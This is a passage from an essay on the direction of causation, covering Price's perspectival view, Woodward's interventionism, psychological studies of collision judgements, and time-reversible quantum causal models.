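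Being outside a system doesn't single out a direction in time, so Price asks whether physics allows a time-symmetric kind of intervention. At least under deterministic laws, we could imagine changing a small region at one moment and using the laws to work out what else must change, both earlier and later. He compares this to remaking the *Star Wars* films. If Harry Potter replaces Luke Skywalker in Episode IV, the writers have to change the prequels as well as the sequels.

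The two colliding balls show what this would mean. After the collision, A moves at −1 m/s and B at 3 m/s. Suppose that B's velocity just afterwards is 5 m/s instead, with no hammer to explain the difference. Calculating forwards, we find that B travels further in the next second. Calculating backwards, we find that A must have come in at 5 m/s instead of 3 m/s. A symmetric intervention on B therefore changes both what A did before and what B does next.

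Price doesn't want to replace our notion of cause with a symmetric one. Scientists don't think this way, because they assume they can vary an experiment without changing what came before it. He also thinks a symmetric notion would hide the interesting possibility that, in quantum physics, an ordinary experimenter might sometimes affect the past. In one explanation of how entangled particles behave, the choice of what to measure influences a particle's properties before it reaches the detector.

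The physicist John Bell, whose theorem lies behind this debate, told Price in a 1988 letter that when he tried to think about backward causation he would "lapse quickly into fatalism". The worry is that the experimenter can't be free to choose a measurement if the particle's earlier properties already reflect that choice. Price answers that this is no worse than the old worry that there are already truths about what we will do tomorrow. A contradiction would arise only if the experimenter could discover the particle's properties in advance and then choose a measurement that didn't fit them. The philosopher Michael Dummett had pointed out that backward causation avoids this contradiction if nobody can find out about the effect before choosing the cause, and quantum theory limits what experimenters can find out.

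David Hume defined causes as coming before their effects, but perspectivalism doesn't. On the perspectival view, an agent takes the past as given only so far as she could know about it before she acts. Her position determines what she can treat as an intervention, but she still has to find out what varies with that intervention.

### Agents who remember the future

In 1993, Menzies and Price thought that all agents would recognise the same causes. The only exception they considered was creatures that can't act at all, like the intelligent trees Dummett imagined. Price has since changed his mind. He imagines a region of the universe where entropy grows towards what we call the past. Intelligent creatures there would remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past, and he thinks they would disagree with us about which events are causes.

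Newton's laws allow two accounts of what the hammer blow to B just after the collision changes. We treat the incoming velocities as given, so we say that the blow changes how B leaves. A reversed agent remembers the outgoing velocities and treats those as given, so she says that it changes how A comes in.

Price compares the disagreement to one about the word "foreigner". People on each side of a border apply it to those on the other side, and neither group is wrong. Foreigners are real, and a census can count them. But who is a foreigner depends on who is speaking, and Price thinks the same is true of which event is the cause.

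The comparison with foreignness works well for the balls alone, because a frictionless collision favours neither direction of time. It works less well once we include the agent who swings the hammer. When we choose our blows by coin toss, they are independent of the balls' incoming velocities but not of their outgoing ones. If a reversed agent chooses hers by coin toss, we should expect the opposite. Anyone with a complete record of the trials could see this difference, whichever direction in time they remember. So someone who thinks the direction of causation belongs to the world can say that the reversed agent is right about her own blows and wrong about ours. For causation to be like foreignness, Price needs the stronger claim that she is right about ours too.

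A reversed agent would also have trouble acting on her view in our region of the universe, which suits agents who remember what we call the past. To her, an egg cooking here looks like Elga's uncooking egg, so almost anything she did to it would spoil the process in ways she couldn't predict. She is suited to her own region. Williams would be more cautious and wouldn't trust our causal concepts to describe her region at all.

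In another of Price's thought experiments, two wormholes connect us to a distant region. Clocks sent through the two wormholes come out running in opposite directions in time, so what we could do in the region seems to depend on which wormhole we take. If entropy grows in one direction there, visitors from one wormhole would find eggs that cook and visitors from the other would find eggs that uncook, which gives us a reason to prefer the first group's account of causes. If the region is in equilibrium, we have no such reason, because the only asymmetry left is the one that visitors bring with them. Perspectivalism is most convincing in that case.

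### Interventions without agents

Woodward agrees that our notion of cause developed because people can manipulate things. But he denies that causes depend on us, and calls it "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our interest in manipulating something creates the connection we use. Human actions have no special status in his definition of an intervention. A doctor who unconsciously favors her healthier patients when giving a new drug acts voluntarily but doesn't intervene in his sense. An event that involves no people may still count as an intervention. Weinberger and colleagues add that we can sensibly ask how changing the mass of a quark would affect the mass of a proton, though nobody could ever make the change.

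He also distinguishes three kinds of agent by how much they understand. One creature might learn that it gets fruit by shaking a branch. Another might understand that this also works when others shake the branch. A third might realise that the wind can shake the fruit loose too. People are like the third creature, so our concept of cause applies to events that involve no agents, even if we acquired it by acting.

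In Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, the question is what the world has to be like for this kind of thinking to succeed. They call the answer the "worldly infrastructure" of causation. Their longer paper compares it to the way we see shapes. The visual system works out shapes from shading by assuming that light comes from above, and this usually works because the sun is overhead. Similarly, causal reasoning relies on several features that much of the world happens to have:

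- Many variables are independent of each other. Coin tosses have nothing to do with share prices, and parents often pass on genes for different traits independently. Medical researchers can therefore treat some genetic differences as natural experiments.
- Interventions are often possible. We don't live in a world where hidden common causes secretly coordinate every experimenter's choices with her results.
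- Large-scale behaviour is often insensitive to small details. If predicting what a bulldozer will do required a theory of its quarks, nobody could study bulldozers.

The list also includes modularity, on which Pearl's surgery depends. The existence of laws doesn't guarantee these features. In general relativity, for example, the quantity that describes matter depends partly on the geometry of space and time, so it isn't clear that we could change the matter and then see how the geometry responds. Weinberger and colleagues conclude that some law-governed systems may not have a straightforward causal description.

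They also sketch physical explanations for some of the features. Gravitational and electrical forces weaken with distance, most large objects are electrically neutral, and the earth's gravity is much stronger than the pull of anything else nearby. Most things around us therefore have little effect on each other. Collisions with surrounding molecules also weaken correlations. Two gas molecules that have just collided have related velocities, but further collisions soon make those velocities practically independent.

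These are good explanations of why there is so much independence, but they are less helpful in explaining why we find it at the start of processes and not at the end. Forces weaken with distance in both directions of time. The laws also permit histories in which correlations between the molecules build up towards the past, and we need an assumption about starting conditions to exclude them. Weinberger and colleagues don't claim to reduce causation to these features, or to say what causes there would be in a world without them.

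Price can accept almost all of this. He agrees that some free actions aren't interventions, such as giving patients a useless drug that cheers them up. We correct first impressions about colour too, once we learn that artificial light can mislead us. Woodward also complains that evolution would have had no reason to make us project causes onto a world of mere correlations. Price answers that "here" and "now" don't mark special places or times in physics either, but a hiker can't use a map without knowing where she is on it.

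Price therefore thinks that his view and Woodward's are closer than they look. When Woodward writes about what "we could manipulate", Price replies that it matters who "we" are, because agents who knew different things in advance would give different answers. He takes an example from Woodward's book. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city, even though the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some, because we don't take that possibility seriously. Woodward admits that such judgements depend partly on our interests.

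The two cases differ, though. Whether we call the stranger's absence a cause depends on our interests, but everyone can agree about what would have happened if he had come. In the reversed agent's case, what would have happened is in dispute. Price maintains that there are at least two equally natural ways to decide what counts as an intervention, and that we use one of them because of how we are placed in time. Weinberger and colleagues have shown that agents don't create the conditions that make causal reasoning work. Their account would also rule out Price's second way if those conditions favour one direction, as initial independence seems to do in our part of the universe.

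### Which ball launches the other?

If people add something to the physical facts when they judge causes, psychologists should be able to detect this in experiments. In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte showed people two small shapes. The first moved until it touched the second, then stopped, and the second moved off at once. People reported seeing the first shape launch the second. If the second shape moved off about a fifth of a second after contact, they instead saw two separate movements. The shapes were only images, so no force passed between them in either case.

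When a moving ball hits a stationary one, the forces on the two balls are equal and opposite. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that it is also true that the stationary ball makes the moving one stop or change direction. Yet people say that the moving ball caused the stationary one to move.

Their judgement also depends on the point of view. Suppose ball A rolls right at 2 m/s and hits an identical ball B, which is at rest. A stops and B rolls away at 2 m/s. In a film shot from a trolley moving right at 2 m/s, A is at rest until B comes in from the right at 2 m/s and knocks it away. Each ball's velocity changes by the same amount as before, but people's judgements about which ball launches the other depend on the reference frame, as Lange and Kording report from work by the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Hongjing Lu.

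Lange and Kording suggest that we judge collisions this way because most objects around us are at rest most of the time. That makes it natural to take the ground as our frame of reference and treat whatever moves as the cause of the change. This is plausible, but the judgements alone don't establish it, since they might also reflect our experience of pushing things.

These findings show that our everyday concept of cause contains an asymmetry that both mechanics and Woodward's theory lack. If we had removed ball A, ball B would have stayed at rest, and if we had removed B, A would have kept rolling. Each ball therefore makes a difference to the other, so an interventionist should call both causes.

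But these experiments provide little evidence about whether causes really come before effects. People who say that A launched B are choosing between two objects that meet at the same moment, not between an earlier event and a later one. The film from the trolley also runs forwards, like the original. An experimenter can't test the direction in time, because she would have to vary it, and that would require people who remember the future.

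Mistakes in some causal judgements don't show that there is nothing to be right about. Lange and Kording mention that if we hear a loud noise just as a light goes out, we may briefly feel that the noise put out the light. We can find out that it didn't by making the noise again. Woodward suggests that people automatically treat their own voluntary actions as interventions and whatever soon follows as the effects. A baby whose leg is tied by a string to a mobile learns this way that kicking moves the mobile. This habit sometimes misleads people, but it would be useless if it didn't usually give the right answer.

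### Quantum models with reversible arrows

In *A time-reversible quantum causal model*, Pienaar (2019) tries to describe the causal structure of quantum systems without giving the arrows a direction. He asks whether the direction of causation is the same for every observer, like a statue's mass, or depends on the observer, like its velocity. The direction could also come entirely from the observer's memory and perception.

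In Pearl's models, data collected without intervening can reveal the direction of some arrows, which suggests that the direction belongs to the system. Quantum physics doesn't allow such passive observation, because any measurement that gives information about a system also disturbs it. Pienaar instead chooses one measurement for each point in the process and repeats it on every run. The measurements must be detailed enough that one can predict the effect of any intervention from their results and the causal graph.

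A suitable measurement of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, has four possible results. If we make it twice in a row, the second result matches the first with probability 1/2, and each of the other three results has probability 1/6. Suppose the qubit starts in a completely random state, so that each first result has probability 1/4. The probability of getting result 1 and then result 2 is 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, and the probability of getting 2 and then 1 is the same. Someone who found the two lists of results without dates couldn't tell which measurement came first.

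Pienaar proves that this happens whenever two conditions hold. The variables must come in layers, so that any influence from one layer on a later one passes through the layers in between. The process must also be "unbiased", meaning it leaves completely random states completely random. The results are then equally compatible with a process in which every arrow is reversed. He infers that the direction isn't an observer-independent property of such a system, and suggests that an observer reveals it, or perhaps produces it, by intervening.

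However, the random starting state does much of the work. Suppose the qubit instead starts in the state that corresponds to result 1. The first result is then 1 with probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. The second result is 1 with probability

1/2 × 1/2 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/3

and both results are 1 with probability 1/4. So when the second result is 1, the first was also 1 in three quarters of cases. But this measurement never gives any result a probability above 1/2, whatever state the qubit is in. No quantum process running from the second measurement to the first could therefore produce these results, and the direction shows up without an intervention. In the same way, the two-bit device lost its direction only when both of its input bits were fair.

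Even when the results fit both causal directions, they don't show that the observer supplies the direction. Data on two ordinary variables that follow bell curves can also fit both directions, and nobody concludes that the observer decides which variable is the cause. Pienaar shows that we can describe some quantum systems without choosing a direction. He leaves open how an observer would contribute one, and whether it would depend on her memory or on a simpler physical relation to the system.

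Most quantum causal models include a direction. Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov (2019), in *Quantum Causal Models*, start from unitary transformations, the reversible changes that isolated quantum systems undergo. They count one system as a cause of another if changing the first would influence the second through such a transformation. They report that running any unitary transformation backwards reverses its causal arrows.

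The arrows of influence don't reverse exactly in the two-bit device. As in Spekkens's example, a influences the second output when we calculate forwards, but the second output doesn't influence a when we calculate backwards. In the quantum version, the second input can also affect the first output, so each input influences both outputs and the arrows reverse exactly. This symmetry supports Rovelli's claim that the basic laws don't give dependence a direction.

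Barrett and colleagues introduce the asymmetry at two other points. They assume that the unobserved sources of noise are independent at the start and that each directly affects only one of the places where someone could intervene. They assume nothing similar about the systems left over at the end. They also assume that an intervention can influence what comes after it in the causal graph but not what comes before. They don't know whether anything more basic justifies these assumptions, and think the answer may depend on the role of boundary conditions in quantum physics.

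A perspectivalist could try to trace both assumptions to agents. Agents make the interventions, and Barrett and colleagues treat the probabilities for the noise as expressing an agent's uncertainty about systems she hasn't observed. But the agent can be wrong to treat the noise sources as independent. If two of them are correlated, her model will give wrong predictions, whichever direction she deliberates in.
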